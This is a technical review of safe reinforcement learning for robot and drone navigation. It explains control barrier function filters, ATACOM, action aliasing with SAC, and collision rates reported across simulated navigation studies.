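A *safety filter* adds the in-flight check that Safe Set Actor-Critic lacks. It sits between the policy and the drone's onboard electronics and replaces any proposed command that would break a safety condition. SAC can still explore at random, because the filter checks those commands too, but the designer has to supply a model of how the robot moves and a formula for what counts as safe.

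### The barrier condition

Most filters of this kind use a *control barrier function* (CBF), a function h of the state that is zero or positive where the robot is safe. In the running example, where the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from the wall, h can be the distance to the wall minus 0.5 m.

Forbidding any decrease in h would keep the drone safe, but it could then never approach anything. The barrier condition limits how fast h may fall:

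ḣ ≥ −k h

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and k is a gain that the designer chooses, in units of 1/s. The literature usually writes this gain as α, which SAC uses for its temperature. If the two sides were always equal, h would decay as h(0)e^(−kt), which never reaches zero. The condition keeps h from falling faster than this, so a drone that starts safe stays safe. At the boundary, where h = 0, the drone may only move along the boundary or away from it.

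To turn this into a rule about commands, the filter needs a model of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, f is how the state changes without a command, and g is how the command acts on it. By the chain rule,

ḣ = ∇h · f + (∇h · g) u

The condition is therefore linear in u, so in any given state a plane separates the allowed commands from the forbidden ones. If the drone reaches each commanded velocity instantly, the condition is ∇h · u ≥ −k h.

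### The nearest allowed command

The filter should interfere as little as possible, so it looks for the allowed command closest to the proposed one, û:

minimise ½‖u − û‖² subject to ∇h · u + k h ≥ 0

This is a *quadratic program*, an optimisation with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. With one constraint, it can be solved by hand. If û already satisfies the condition, the answer is û. Otherwise the nearest point on the plane lies straight along ∇h, so u = û + η∇h, and requiring equality in the condition gives

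η = −( ∇h · û + k h ) / ‖∇h‖²

If the wall is 2 m away, so that h = 1.5 m, and the gain k is 1/s, the drone may approach at no more than 1.5 m/s. If the policy proposes 3 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s along it, the filter reduces the first to 1.5 m/s and leaves the second unchanged. The limit shrinks as the drone gets closer, to 0.5 m/s at 1 m from the wall. If the policy keeps proposing 3 m/s towards the wall, the drone is 7 cm from the margin after three seconds and never reaches it. Each command lasts 10 ms, during which h falls by at most 1%, so the discrete steps don't carry the drone past the margin. A single step could do so if k times the step length exceeded 1.

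A filter can also bring the drone to a standstill. If a SAC policy's mean action points straight at the centre of the pillar, the filter gradually removes the whole command, and the drone creeps up to the margin and stays there. It avoids a crash but fails to complete the flight. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, together with limit cycles, in which the robot circles for ever.

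### A drone that cannot stop in time

The limit of 1.5 m/s assumes that the drone changes speed instantly. Its usual braking of 4 m/s² is enough to keep to the shrinking limit, which requires a deceleration of k times the speed, or 1.5 m/s². But if a heavy payload cuts its braking to 0.5 m/s², the drone needs 2.25 m to stop from 1.5 m/s, and the wall is 2 m away. Even under full braking, it hits the wall at 0.5 m/s, although the filter allowed the initial speed of 1.5 m/s.

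Even a drone that brakes well can enter the margin if the gain is too high. With k = 3, the filter allows 3 m/s when the drone is 1 m from the margin. The normal drone needs 1.125 m to stop from that speed, so it ends up 12.5 cm inside the margin.

The drone's real input is acceleration, but h depends only on position, so the input first appears in the second derivative of h. The number of derivatives needed before the input appears is the *relative degree*, which is two here. In an example from *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021), the distance between two cars has relative degree two if the input is an idealised accelerator, and three or more if it is the actual engine throttle. According to *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024), a first-order filter needs relative degree one everywhere. Where the relative degree is higher, ∇h ·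 g is zero, so the command drops out of the condition and the filter no longer restricts it.

*Higher-order* barrier functions repeat the construction. The designer defines a second barrier from the first,

ψ = ḣ + k₁h

and requires ψ̇ ≥ −k₂ψ. This keeps ψ from going negative, which is the original barrier condition on h, which in turn keeps h from going negative. Both have to be non-negative at the start. For a drone approaching the wall at speed v and braking at b, the requirement works out to

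b ≥ (k₁ + k₂) v − k₁k₂ h

*When are safety filters safe?* (2025) calls the version with constant gains an exponential barrier function and notes that the general version replaces these gains with other increasing functions.

With both gains at 1/s, a drone travelling at 1.5 m/s with h = 1.5 must brake at 1.5 m/s² or more. The heavy drone can't, so the quadratic program has no solution once it includes the limit on braking. Lowering both gains to 0.577/s keeps the required braking at or below 0.5 m/s² within 1.5 m of the margin, as long as the drone starts with ψ non-negative. The highest permitted speed at h = 1.5 then falls to 0.87 m/s, although the drone could physically stop in time from 1.22 m/s. A barrier that subtracts the braking distance, like Derajić's correction, would allow 1.22 m/s.

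*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a systematic way to do this kind of check for linear models with linear safety limits. A linear program certifies a region where the filter always has a solution, and it helps choose the last gain. The paper's conditions also identify conflicts that no choice of gains can remove.

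### Moving along the constraint surface

While a filter corrects actions after the policy has proposed them, ATACOM ("Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold") changes which actions SAC can propose. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) gives its full theory.

ATACOM adds a *slack variable* μ that must equal the remaining safety margin h(s), so that h(s) − μ = 0. The pairs (s, μ) that satisfy this equation form a surface called the *constraint manifold*. The robot is safe as long as (s, μ) stays on this surface with μ ≥ 0. The slack changes at a rate a(μ)w, where w is an artificial command and a(μ) shrinks to zero as μ does, so the slack never reaches zero in finite time.

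To stay on the surface, h and μ must change at the same rate. For a drone approaching the wall at speed v, this means v + a(μ)w = 0. There are two unknowns and one equation, which leaves a single free direction along the surface. SAC chooses one number u, the distance to move in that direction, and the drone executes

v = u · a(μ) / √(1 + a(μ)²)

This example applies the exponential form used by Liu and colleagues, a(μ) = e^(βμ) − 1, to a proposed action of 3 m/s, with β set to 1 per metre. The barrier filter has a gain of 1 per second.

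| Distance to the margin | Barrier filter, towards the wall | ATACOM, towards the wall | Barrier filter, away from the wall | ATACOM, away from the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.5 m/s | 2.88 m/s | 3 m/s | 2.88 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 1.63 m/s | 3 m/s | 1.63 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.31 m/s | 3 m/s | 0.31 m/s |

ATACOM scales every command smoothly and needs only matrix operations, with no optimisation in flight. A drawback of the original version, shown in the last column, is that it also slows a drone that is trying to leave the wall.

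The complete controller has two more terms. One cancels any drift towards the constraint, such as when an obstacle moves towards the robot. The other pulls the robot back to the surface if it leaves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) describes this second term as necessary because a computer acts in discrete time steps. That paper extended ATACOM to mobile robots and arms, using neural networks to estimate the distance to complicated shapes.

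Liu and colleagues prove that a robot starting on the surface stays on it and that one starting near it is drawn back. SAC draws a new random command at every step, which breaks the proof's assumption of a continuous controller. They therefore treat the robot as a system that switches between controllers, and show that the result still holds if each command lasts for some minimum time. The wall problem returns under acceleration control, where a constraint on position alone violates the theorem's assumptions. They fix this by constraining a combination of position and speed, like ψ above.

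### Learning the constraint

*Distributional ATACOM* (D-ATACOM), introduced by Günster and colleagues, no longer requires the designer to write down a constraint, though the robot's dynamics must still be known. A network estimates the mean and spread of future violation from each state, and ATACOM constrains the CVaR of that violation to stay below a threshold δ. The threshold rises when violation in recent episodes is below a set budget and falls when it is above.

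Günster and colleagues compared D-ATACOM with SAC, Lagrangian SAC, WCSAC and two on-policy methods, running each with 25 seeds after a separate search over settings. In the first task, a cart had to carry an upright pole along a rail until the pole's tip reached a target, without letting the pole tilt more than 90 degrees. SAC outperformed the constrained methods by ignoring the angle limit. Among the constrained methods, D-ATACOM learned fastest, with small violations.

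The reward in this task depended only on the distance from the pole's tip to the target. SAC received no penalty for tilting the pole, so the result doesn't test plain SAC.

D-ATACOM was also sensitive to its cost budget. With budgets of 0.1 and 5, it learned to balance the pole at the starting position and never approached the target, because δ shrank towards zero. Günster and colleagues used a budget of 40 for the main comparison. Budgets that could not be met affected WCSAC less, because a larger multiplier penalises violations more heavily without forbidding them.

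The second task is closer to the drone's. A simulated wheeled robot, the TIAGo++, had to reach a goal while a second robot, a Fetch, drove between random targets and waved its arm. The TIAGo++ could observe the position of the Fetch's gripper but not its joints. D-ATACOM clearly beat the other methods on both safety and final performance, and only its policy actively dodged the other robot. Günster and colleagues suggest that the Lagrangian methods got stuck because the detour needed for safety conflicted with the reward for approaching the goal. D-ATACOM has an inherent advantage in this comparison because it has a model of how the robot moves and can use the obstacle's measured speed.

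The third task, in which a flat three-jointed arm plays air hockey, directly tests the wall problem. The policy commanded accelerations. When ATACOM's constraint ignored stopping, it committed violations about as badly as SAC and earned a similar return. It stayed safe when the constraint took stopping into account, so the choice of constraint mattered more than having a safety layer.

### The quadrotor with a moving target

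*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed the drawback in the last column of the table. Its version, ATACOM-DC, computes which constraints a proposed action would bring the robot closer to and applies the scaling only for those, so a drone leaving the wall does so at full speed.

The work appeared in July 2026. Every comparison used SAC as the learning algorithm, with 15 seeds for each. In the main drone task, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a target moving in a figure of eight in a confined space with a large cylinder in the middle. The policy set the total thrust and three torques. The drone had to avoid the cylinder, stay inside the space and limit its speed of rotation about the vertical axis.

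SAC without constraints tracked the target better, but its final policy still broke the limits. ATACOM-DC kept violations near zero throughout training, and its final tracking was similar. The target's figure-of-eight path crosses itself at the centre, where the cylinder stands, so following it closely probably meant entering the forbidden region. More training would not fix this, because the violations were part of the better-scoring policy. As with the cart-pole, the baseline seems to have had no collision penalty, so SAC with a well-chosen penalty might have done better.

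In tests by Zhang and colleagues, SAC always failed to learn quadrotor control when the policy set the four rotor speeds. In this experiment, it learned to track well by setting thrust and torques, which is no less direct a form of control, so the difficulty depends on the task and the set-up.

Magliano and colleagues conclude that SAC's best policy is safe for some tasks and unsafe for others. They name the quadrotor and the acceleration-controlled version of planar air hockey as the unsafe cases, which leaves the velocity-controlled version as the safe one. The two air hockey versions differ only in the type of command. With velocity commands, the arm can stop its mallet at the edge of the table almost at will, and it can hit the puck well without crossing the edge. On a harder version with a seven-jointed industrial arm, SAC failed to learn the task without the constraint information.

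The direction-dependent scaling made learning faster than with the original ATACOM on all the tasks. Violations were generally lower or comparable, except in the first epochs, when the robot moved more. On the industrial arm, the faster motion caused small violations because the model left out the torques and the controller that tracked the velocity commands.

### Proposed and executed actions

With a filter, each step has two actions, the one SAC proposed and the one the robot executed. The replay buffer can store either, and the choice affects what the critic learns.

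Suppose SAC stores the proposed actions and treats the safety filter as part of the environment. At 2 m from the wall, the filter reduces any proposed speed between 1.5 and 3 m/s to 1.5 m/s, so the reward and next state are the same. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. An accurate critic gives every speed in that range the same value, so its gradient there is zero and doesn't push the policy from 2.5 m/s towards 1.5 m/s, or towards a slower speed that might be better.

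Alternatively, the critic can learn from executed actions. Both the policy update and the critic's target at the next state must then pass each proposal through the filter before the critic scores it. Otherwise the critic would have to score proposals such as 2.5 m/s, which never appear in its data. But changing the proposal from 2.5 to 2.6 m/s leaves the filtered speed at 1.5 m/s, so the slope through the filter is zero again.

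Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two arrangements have the same optimal value, then test both with TD3 and A2C, an on-policy method. For TD3, putting the filter in the environment usually worked better. They explain this by noting that an imperfect critic is never quite flat, whereas the filter's slope always vanishes. For A2C, the two arrangements were identical because its critic doesn't take the action as an input. Their theory doesn't cover SAC, but SAC also has a critic that scores actions and backpropagates through those actions, so it should suffer from aliasing much as TD3 does.

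A common remedy is to subtract w‖u − û‖² from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. This restores a slope but changes the objective. With w = 0.1 and speeds in m/s, cutting 3 m/s to 1.5 m/s incurs a penalty of 0.225, which exceeds the example drone's maximum reward for progress in one step. Markgraf and colleagues found that such penalties clearly helped A2C balance a pendulum and a quadrotor but slightly hurt it in a navigation task, where the shortest route passes close to the obstacles. For TD3, a filter inside the policy with a suitable extra loss matched or beat the penalised alternative but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

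SAC's entropy term adds another problem if it is computed on the proposed commands, because commands that the filter makes identical still count as variety. At the margin, the filter turns every command towards the wall into a hover. A policy that spreads its proposals evenly over those commands has an entropy of 0 on the scaled range, well above the default target of −1, even though the drone only hovers. This gives SAC a small incentive to push against the filter. The policy is safe while the filter works, but without it the drone would fly straight towards the wall.

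Using the entropy of the executed actions doesn't work with this type of filter. The filter moves all the probability beyond the limit onto a single command, where the logarithm in SAC's target would be infinite. Markgraf and colleagues also note that the resulting distribution has no usable formula in general.

ATACOM avoids the pile-up because it scales commands without merging them. In the 2024 theory, the constraint is fixed, and the buffer stores proposals. Günster and colleagues had to store executed actions, because their constraint changes during training and the same proposal leads to different motions at different times. They correct the entropy for the scaling:

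log p(a|s) = log π(u|s) − log |B|

where |B| is the factor by which ATACOM stretches or shrinks the action. At 10 cm from the margin in the table, the factor is about 0.1, so the executed action has 2.3 less entropy than the proposal. At a temperature of 0.2, that costs about 0.45 of soft reward per step. The entropy bonus then favours staying away from the wall, the opposite of its effect with a filter that merges commands. Changes in the constraint also change the entropy already included in the critic's estimates, but Günster and colleagues consider the effect negligible because the temperature scales it down.

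### SAC as the tuner of a filter

SAC can also adjust the filter's gain k while another controller drives the robot. A low gain keeps the robot cautious but can leave it stuck at the entrance to a narrow passage, while a high gain lets it approach obstacles too fast. *Soft Actor-Critic-based Control Barrier Adaptation for Robust Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Mohammad and Bezzo, 2025) trained a SAC policy to change the gain continuously, based on the robot's speed, its intended command, the nearest obstacle and its progress along a planned path. The reward penalised collisions, violations of the barrier condition and abrupt changes in the gain.

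In theory, this arrangement protects the robot from SAC's mistakes, because SAC would only choose how cautious to be. Even if the gain varies over time, the condition keeps h above h(0) times e raised to minus the accumulated gain, which stays positive.

The policy was trained in 40 cluttered simulated worlds and tested in 50 others, with five runs in each. A wheeled Jackal robot drove with one of two controllers. *Model predictive control* (MPC) planned 15 steps ahead and applied the barrier condition to the whole plan. A simpler proportional-derivative (PD) controller corrected the current path-tracking error, and a filter then adjusted its command. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal.

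| | MPC | PD controller |
|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 71% | 65% |
| Barrier with a fixed gain | 78% | 68% |
| Barrier with a gain set by SAC | 98% | 72% |

SAC's tuning made a large difference with MPC and a small one with the PD controller. Mohammad and Bezzo attribute this to the filter considering only the nearest obstacle at the present moment. With a tuned barrier, the PD controller failed in about 70 of 250 runs.

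The paper describes collisions under a fixed gain, which the barrier should in theory have prevented. With a gain of 0.5, the robot came so close to obstacles that avoiding them needed more than its motors could deliver. The formula for the barrier function h makes this likely. It multiplies the distance to the obstacle by an exponential factor that depends on heading and speed, so braking affects h in proportion to the distance left, and not at all at the obstacle's edge. In a head-on approach, the deceleration the barrier condition requires grows without limit as the gap closes. SAC learned to lower the gain early enough to avoid such situations, so in practice safety depended on the learned policy as well as on the barrier.

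The same policy, trained only in simulation, then ran on two real robots with MPC. The Jackal crossed a winding course and a cluttered "forest", and Spot, a four-legged robot, reached a goal inside a narrow office corridor. Both crashed without the barrier. These runs are demonstrations with static obstacles and don't establish a failure rate.

In *SEA-Nav*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot's navigation policy with PPO and had the same network output the velocity command and the barrier gain. They argue against adding a filter only after training, because a policy trained without one proposes commands that conflict with it. On their hardest simulated maps, the robot collided in 5.0% of runs with the barrier and 11.7% without it, averaged over three training runs.

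### When an assumption fails

The guarantees differ in what they need and in what they cover.

| Method | What the designer supplies | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| First-order barrier filter | model, obstacle positions, a barrier of relative degree one | every moment, while an allowed command exists |
| Higher-order barrier filter | the same, with gains matched to the actuators | every moment, while an allowed command exists |
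| ATACOM and ATACOM-DC | model, smooth constraints, no more active limits than commands | every moment, if the actuators can deliver the command |
| D-ATACOM | model and a cost budget | no guarantee at each step, because the constraint is an estimate |
| SAC-tuned barrier | model, distance map, a range for the gain | the same as the underlying filter |

Real drones drift in ways that the dynamics model omits. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to dynamics that differ from the model. The barrier condition helps because it also applies outside the safe set, where it requires h to rise. Suppose a draught pushes the drone towards the wall at 0.2 m/s and the policy keeps pushing too. With a gain of 1/s, the drone settles 20 cm into the 0.5 m margin, where the filter commands a retreat at 0.2 m/s that cancels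 the draught, so the drone does not reach the wall.

Liu and colleagues prove a similar bound for ATACOM. The violation is at most the size of the disturbance times the steepness of the constraint, divided by the strength of the pull back to the surface. For the same draught, a steepness of 1 and a pull of 10/s, the violation is at most 2 cm. Both bounds require a limit on the disturbance, and a stronger pull requires stronger actuators.

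D-ATACOM reacts differently because it learns its constraint from experience. When Günster and colleagues added random disturbances and unmodelled damping to the air hockey simulator, return fell as the disturbances grew, but safety stayed about the same. However, the robot has to enter unsafe states to learn where they are, which Günster and colleagues name as an obstacle to training on real machines.

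**Obstacle positions.** If the sensors overestimate the distance to the wall by 10 cm, the whole margin moves 10 cm closer to the wall. If they miss an obstacle entirely, the filter has no constraint for it. If a person walks towards the drone at 1 m/s and the filter treats the person as stationary, a gain of 1/s makes the drone retreat at only 0.5 m/s when the person has crossed the 0.5 m margin, so the person walks into it. ATACOM's drift term can prevent this, but it needs the obstacle's velocity, which Liu and colleagues suggest estimating from successive positions.

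**An allowed command exists.** A palm-sized drone in the middle of a gap 0.8 m wide, with a 0.5 m margin on each side, is 10 cm inside both margins. One constraint requires it to move left and the other requires it to move right, so the quadratic program has no solution even though the drone fits through the gap. The software must then do something the theory doesn't cover, such as hover or relax a margin. ATACOM requires that there be no more active limits than commands, which rules out some of these conflicts.

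Chen and colleagues merge all the obstacle readings into one smooth barrier, which keeps the robot from jerking back and forth when the nearest wall changes. Exactly between two walls, though, their slopes cancel, and the formula for the correction divides by nearly zero. Adding a small constant to the denominator keeps the correction finite but always slightly too small. With a constant of 0.1, the filter in the wall example would let through a speed of 1.64 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s. They state that their layer does not guarantee zero collisions because of discrete time steps and sensor noise.

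ATACOM's condition on the number of active limits guarantees that a solution exists when commands are unbounded, but Liu and colleagues point out that it is not enough when they are bounded. Their theorem therefore assumes separately that the actuators can deliver the required command throughout the region. For the heavy drone, that assumption fails once it is approaching the wall too fast to stop in time, and a filter that first intervenes at that point cannot prevent the collision. The speed limit has to apply earlier, so the designer needs to know how hard the drone can brake with its actual payload and a nearly empty battery.

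## Simulated navigation studies: ground robots and drones

Most researchers who train SAC to navigate put a collision penalty in the reward and use no cost limit or safety filter. They train in a simulator and count how often the robot reaches its goal. These studies are the most direct test of plain SAC, but few report collisions separately, and some of the algorithms with SAC in their name include a constraint.

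### Obstacles that never move

Lee and Moon (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-based UAV Navigation and Control*, trained SAC to land a simulated drone on a small square. It moved forward and descended at constant speeds, and the policy controlled only the torque that turned the drone left or right. The start, goal and nine pillars stayed in the same places on every flight. The policy observed the drone's position and heading but not the pillars, so it had to memorise a route.

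The drone received a penalty of 10 for each time step it spent in or very close to a pillar. Flying straight through one would take about 11 steps and lose 110 points, while the best route round the pillars scored only about 2 points less than the ideal route in an empty room. SAC's policy did go round the pillars, but it reached the landing square on only 33 of 2,000 training flights. It reached the square 32 times without pillars, so the main difficulty was hitting a small target.

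Lee and Moon's remedy was *hindsight experience replay*, which stores each flight a second time with a place the drone reached as the goal. This raised the count to 568 landings with pillars and 667 without. They also showed one successful path at four times the speed and one among 16 pillars, and concluded that the method works in any environment, but two paths can't support that conclusion.

Deflesselle, Daniel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Maneuvering of Double-Ackermann-Steering Robots with a Soft Actor-Critic Framework*, combined SAC with hindsight replay and CrossQ, a variant that uses batch normalisation instead of target networks. They simulated a 100 kg rover that steers with both its front and rear wheels and cannot turn on the spot. The policy set forward and turning speed 40 times a second, and its inputs included the exact position of the single stationary obstacle.

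The rover reached 97% of its targets, and 95% when a new random seed generated them. An earlier reinforcement learning method reached 29% and 24%. Deflesselle and colleagues don't report a collision rate or the number of test runs. They define success in one place as reaching the target without a collision, but in the description of training as getting within 15 cm of the target. Each step within 5 cm of the obstacle carried a penalty of 10, compared with 1 for an ordinary step, so a step that close was penalized as much as about a quarter of a second of ordinary driving. A policy that spent two steps that close to the obstacle would receive a smaller total penalty if doing so saved more than half a second.

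### Wheeled robots with laser scanners

Most ground robots in this literature detect obstacles with LiDAR, a laser scanner. *A Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Robot Navigation Method Using LiDAR* (2024) is one example, but despite its title, its results below are not evidence about plain SAC. Its SAC has a separate cost for coming close to obstacles and a Lagrange multiplier, and in the full method a conventional path planner takes over whenever the robot is in danger. Without the planner, the constrained SAC reached a 96% success rate after 887 training episodes, while PPO needed 4,751 to reach 94%. Adding the planner's data cut collisions during training from 305 to 113. The simulated tests used target points on the training map.

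Ali (2024), in *Robot Exploration and Navigation in Unseen Environments Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared SAC with TD3 on a simulated Jackal robot with a 249-beam scanner. The policies controlled the robot's forward and turning speeds. At the end of training, SAC reached the goal in 69% of episodes and collided in 26%. Ali then tested the robot on 1,000 paths in one world it had not trained in. SAC completed 46% and collided on 54%, while TD3 completed 52% and collided on 48%. Some of the other figures look unreliable. According to the training summary, SAC needed 72 steps and 172 seconds per path and TD3 needed 28 steps and 5.7 seconds, so a SAC step would have lasted about 12 times as long as a TD3 step.

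Deng and Chen (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Navigation for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments*, used SAC as a baseline for their modified TD3. They trained a simulated TurtleBot 3 in a 6 m square room, then tested it in three new layouts with six fixed obstacles and four, six or eight moving ones. Over 300 runs per layout, SAC's success rates were 96.7%, 95.0% and 88.0%, respectively. Collisions and runs longer than 50 seconds counted as failures.

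Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, set a more realistic task. A scanner at ankle height detects a pedestrian's legs but not the shoes, which stick out 20 to 30 cm in front, so their simulator hides the shoes from the scanner and counts contact with them as a collision. They trained the same network with PPO, SAC and TQC, a variant of SAC that reduces overestimation by discarding its critics' highest predictions. The robot chose a new speed and turning rate every 0.15 seconds, so at the highest speed limit, 2 m/s, it could travel 30 cm between commands.

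The penalties depended on the type of collision. The robot was penalized 50 for an "active" collision, in which it drives into someone in front of it, and 30 for hitting a wall. The penalty for a "passive" collision was only 3.5, less than the 9 for running out of time. The passive category also includes contact with a person outside the robot's front 90° while the robot is moving, so a robot about to time out would be penalized less for brushing against someone sideways than for waiting. In six layouts it had not trained in, SAC reached the goal in 88.3% of runs, and most of the failures were apparently active collisions.

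### Drones in ducts and forests

The clearest failure comes from *Autonomous UAV Flight Navigation in Confined Spaces* (2025), in which a simulated drone flew through a system of ducts. PPO learned the task, but SAC never finished the course in 650,000 steps. Its flights normally ended in a crash, with about one crash per episode. SAC's average reward still rose from about 2,000 to 5,400 because it learned to pass up to three waypoints before crashing, so the reward curve alone would have looked like steady progress.

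The paper attributes the failure to SAC's reuse of old data, which made it specialise in the first part of the course. A duct also requires precise commands for a long time, and in such tasks the entropy bonus can lead SAC to a worse policy, as it did on the path-tracking tasks. Poor settings could also explain the failure, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these three explanations.

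*Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared a constrained version of PPO with plain SAC, TD3 and PPO. The drone flew through a simulated forest 40 m square with randomly placed pillars, choosing its velocity from a sparse laser scan with a range of only 4 m. It received a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 50 for a collision. SAC's success rate was 86.7% with 100 pillars, 73.4% with 200 and 66.4% with 300.

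*Dynamic-TD3* (2026), which proposes another modified TD3, reports a 62% success rate for SAC among fixed and moving obstacles. SAC flew shorter paths and used less energy than the other methods, and the paper attributes its crashes to aggressive routes. Too small a penalty would produce such routes, but the paper doesn't test a larger one. *SaferSAC* (Su and Zhu, 2026) modifies SAC itself, solving an optimisation problem to adjust the limits on speed and turning rate to the surroundings. It reports substantially higher success rates than its baselines in complex environments, but SaferSAC is also a constrained method.

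### Collision rates for plain SAC

Only two of these sources report a collision rate for plain SAC. For the others, the table shows the share of runs that failed for any reason, marked ≤ because the collision rate can't be higher than that. The TD3 and PPO columns use the same measure where the source has a comparable figure.

| Source | Scenes and runs | Plain SAC | TD3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
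| Ali | one unseen world, fixed obstacles; 1,000 runs | 54% | 48% | – |
| Deng and Chen | new layout, 4 moving obstacles; 300 runs | ≤ 3.3% | ≤ 4.0% | – |
| Deng and Chen | new layout, 6 moving obstacles; 300 runs | ≤ 5.0% | ≤ 6.0% | – |
| Deng and Chen | new layout, 8 moving obstacles; 300 runs | ≤ 12.0% | ≤ 9.7% | – |
| Vaglio and colleagues | six unseen layouts, walking people | ≤ 11.7% | – | – |
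| Zhang, Gao and colleagues | forest, 100 pillars; 128 flights | ≤ 13.3% | ≤ 7.0% | ≤ 16.4% |
| Zhang, Gao and colleagues | forest, 200 pillars; 128 flights | ≤ 26.6% | ≤ 10.9% | ≤ 30.5% |
| Zhang, Gao and colleagues | forest, 300 pillars; 128 flights | ≤ 33.6% | ≤ 20.3% | ≤ 39.1% |
| *Dynamic-TD3* | fixed and moving obstacles | ≤ 38% | – | – |
| *Autonomous UAV Flight Navigation in Confined Spaces* | ducts; training flights over 650,000 steps | about 100% | – | – |

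The figure of 128 flights is inferred from the forest success rates, which are all multiples of 1/128. In the densest forest, SAC failed on 43 of them. If every failure was a crash, that is about 340 crashes per 1,000 flights, though with so few flights the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 250 to 420. The 1% chance limit in the drone and pillar example would allow 10 per 1,000. Even SAC's best result in the table, 10 failures in 300 runs, doesn't show that it would meet that limit.

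### Constraints added to other learners

Zhang, Gao and colleagues built their method in stages, using PPO throughout, so the effect of the constraint can be seen separately. They first gave the learner a more efficient network for reading the laser scan. They then added a cost for collisions and for flying too close to obstacles, with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the average cost under a limit. In the densest forest, the constraint reduced failures from 43 of 128 flights to 17. Training first in sparser forests reduced them to 7.

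All of these versions kept the collision penalty in the reward, so comparing them comes close to testing the effect of adding a constraint to the penalty. However, Zhang, Gao and colleagues did not try other penalty sizes or report how much results varied between training runs. Comparing the 7 failures with SAC's 43 is less useful, because the SAC baseline lacked the new network and the gradual training as well as the constraint.

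Naeem and Haque (2026), in *Zero-Shot, Safe and Time-Efficient UAV Navigation via Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, used a TD3 variant that keeps successful and unsuccessful flights in separate replay buffers. They trained it in a large, nearly empty area and tested it, without retraining, in a smaller one with about 200 times the obstacle density. During the tests, a filter corrected the policy's commands using a control barrier function and a *control Lyapunov function*, which requires the drone to keep getting closer to its goal. The table shows how 100 flights to a fixed goal ended.

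| Controller | Reached goal | Collided | Left the area | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone, 1 decision per second | 44 | 2 | 51 | 3 |
| Policy alone, 10 decisions per second | 73 | 4 | 22 | 1 |
| With the goal-seeking condition | 75 | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| With the goal-seeking and barrier conditions | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The filter raised the drone's success rate mainly by keeping it inside the flight area. The policy alone rarely crashed, and its main failure was flying out of the area. Pulling the drone towards the goal stopped this but caused 20 more collisions, which the barrier then prevented. The policy alone collided in 4 of 100 flights and the full filter in 1, a difference that could be due to chance. With a moving goal, the policy alone collided 3 times and the full filter twice.

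The remaining collisions probably happened when an obstacle approached faster than the drone could retreat, leaving no allowed command. When Naeem and Haque removed the drone's speed limit, the collisions disappeared in both tests, but real drones have speed limits.

### Who did the tuning

Every paper here that proposes an algorithm reports that its own algorithm performed best. Some of these algorithms are variants of SAC, while others are built on TD3 or PPO and reportedly outperform plain SAC. Researchers have more reason to keep adjusting their own method until it works than to do the same for a baseline.

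Giving every algorithm the same settings doesn't solve this, because settings that suit one can make another perform badly. In Raffin's tests, the wide action range badly hurt SAC's performance but not PPO's. *Bridging Deep Reinforcement Learning and Motion Planning for Model-Free Navigation* (2025) compares PPO, SAC and TD3 on a drone in a four-storey maze and a ground robot in a flat one, and gives the baselines the same settings within each environment for fairness. A poor result for an untuned SAC is evidence about that configuration, but only weak evidence about the algorithm.

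The way a policy is selected can also make the favoured method look better than it is. *Shared Voxel-Map-Based Cooperative Indoor UAV Guidance* (2026) used SAC to train several drones to fly through simulated corridors and kept only the saved policies that succeeded on every training corridor. It then tested these on harder corridors, some of them unseen, and picked the most robust for detailed evaluation. Any of those harder corridors reused in the final evaluation were no longer a fair test, because they had been used to choose the policy.

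### Familiar scenes

Naeem and Haque found that a policy trained with fixed obstacle positions reached the goal in 774 of 1,000 test flights, while one trained with random positions reached it in 962. Lee and Moon used only fixed obstacle positions, as did Deflesselle and colleagues, so their policies may depend on those positions.

Obstacle size can matter as much as position. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) trained SAC and TD3 with 20 seeds each, with and without a reward term that acts like a repulsive force around obstacles. Without the term, TD3 had a 100% safe success rate at the obstacle size used in training, but the rate fell to 68.2% at a slightly larger radius of 3.5 cm and to 18.3% at 4 cm. With the term, TD3 scored lower at the training size, at 88.7%, but still reached 85.5% at the largest size.

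SAC showed the same pattern. On larger obstacles, the extra term raised its safe success rate by 15 to 82 percentage points. Two of the 20 seeds trained with the term did very badly, and the other 18 averaged 94.6% at every size. The pattern probably arises because a contact penalty is zero until contact, so a policy that passes a millimetre from the pillar scores as well as one that leaves a wide gap, and slightly better if its path is shorter. This may be the most important result here for plain SAC, because its policy scored perfectly on familiar obstacles while leaving almost no margin.

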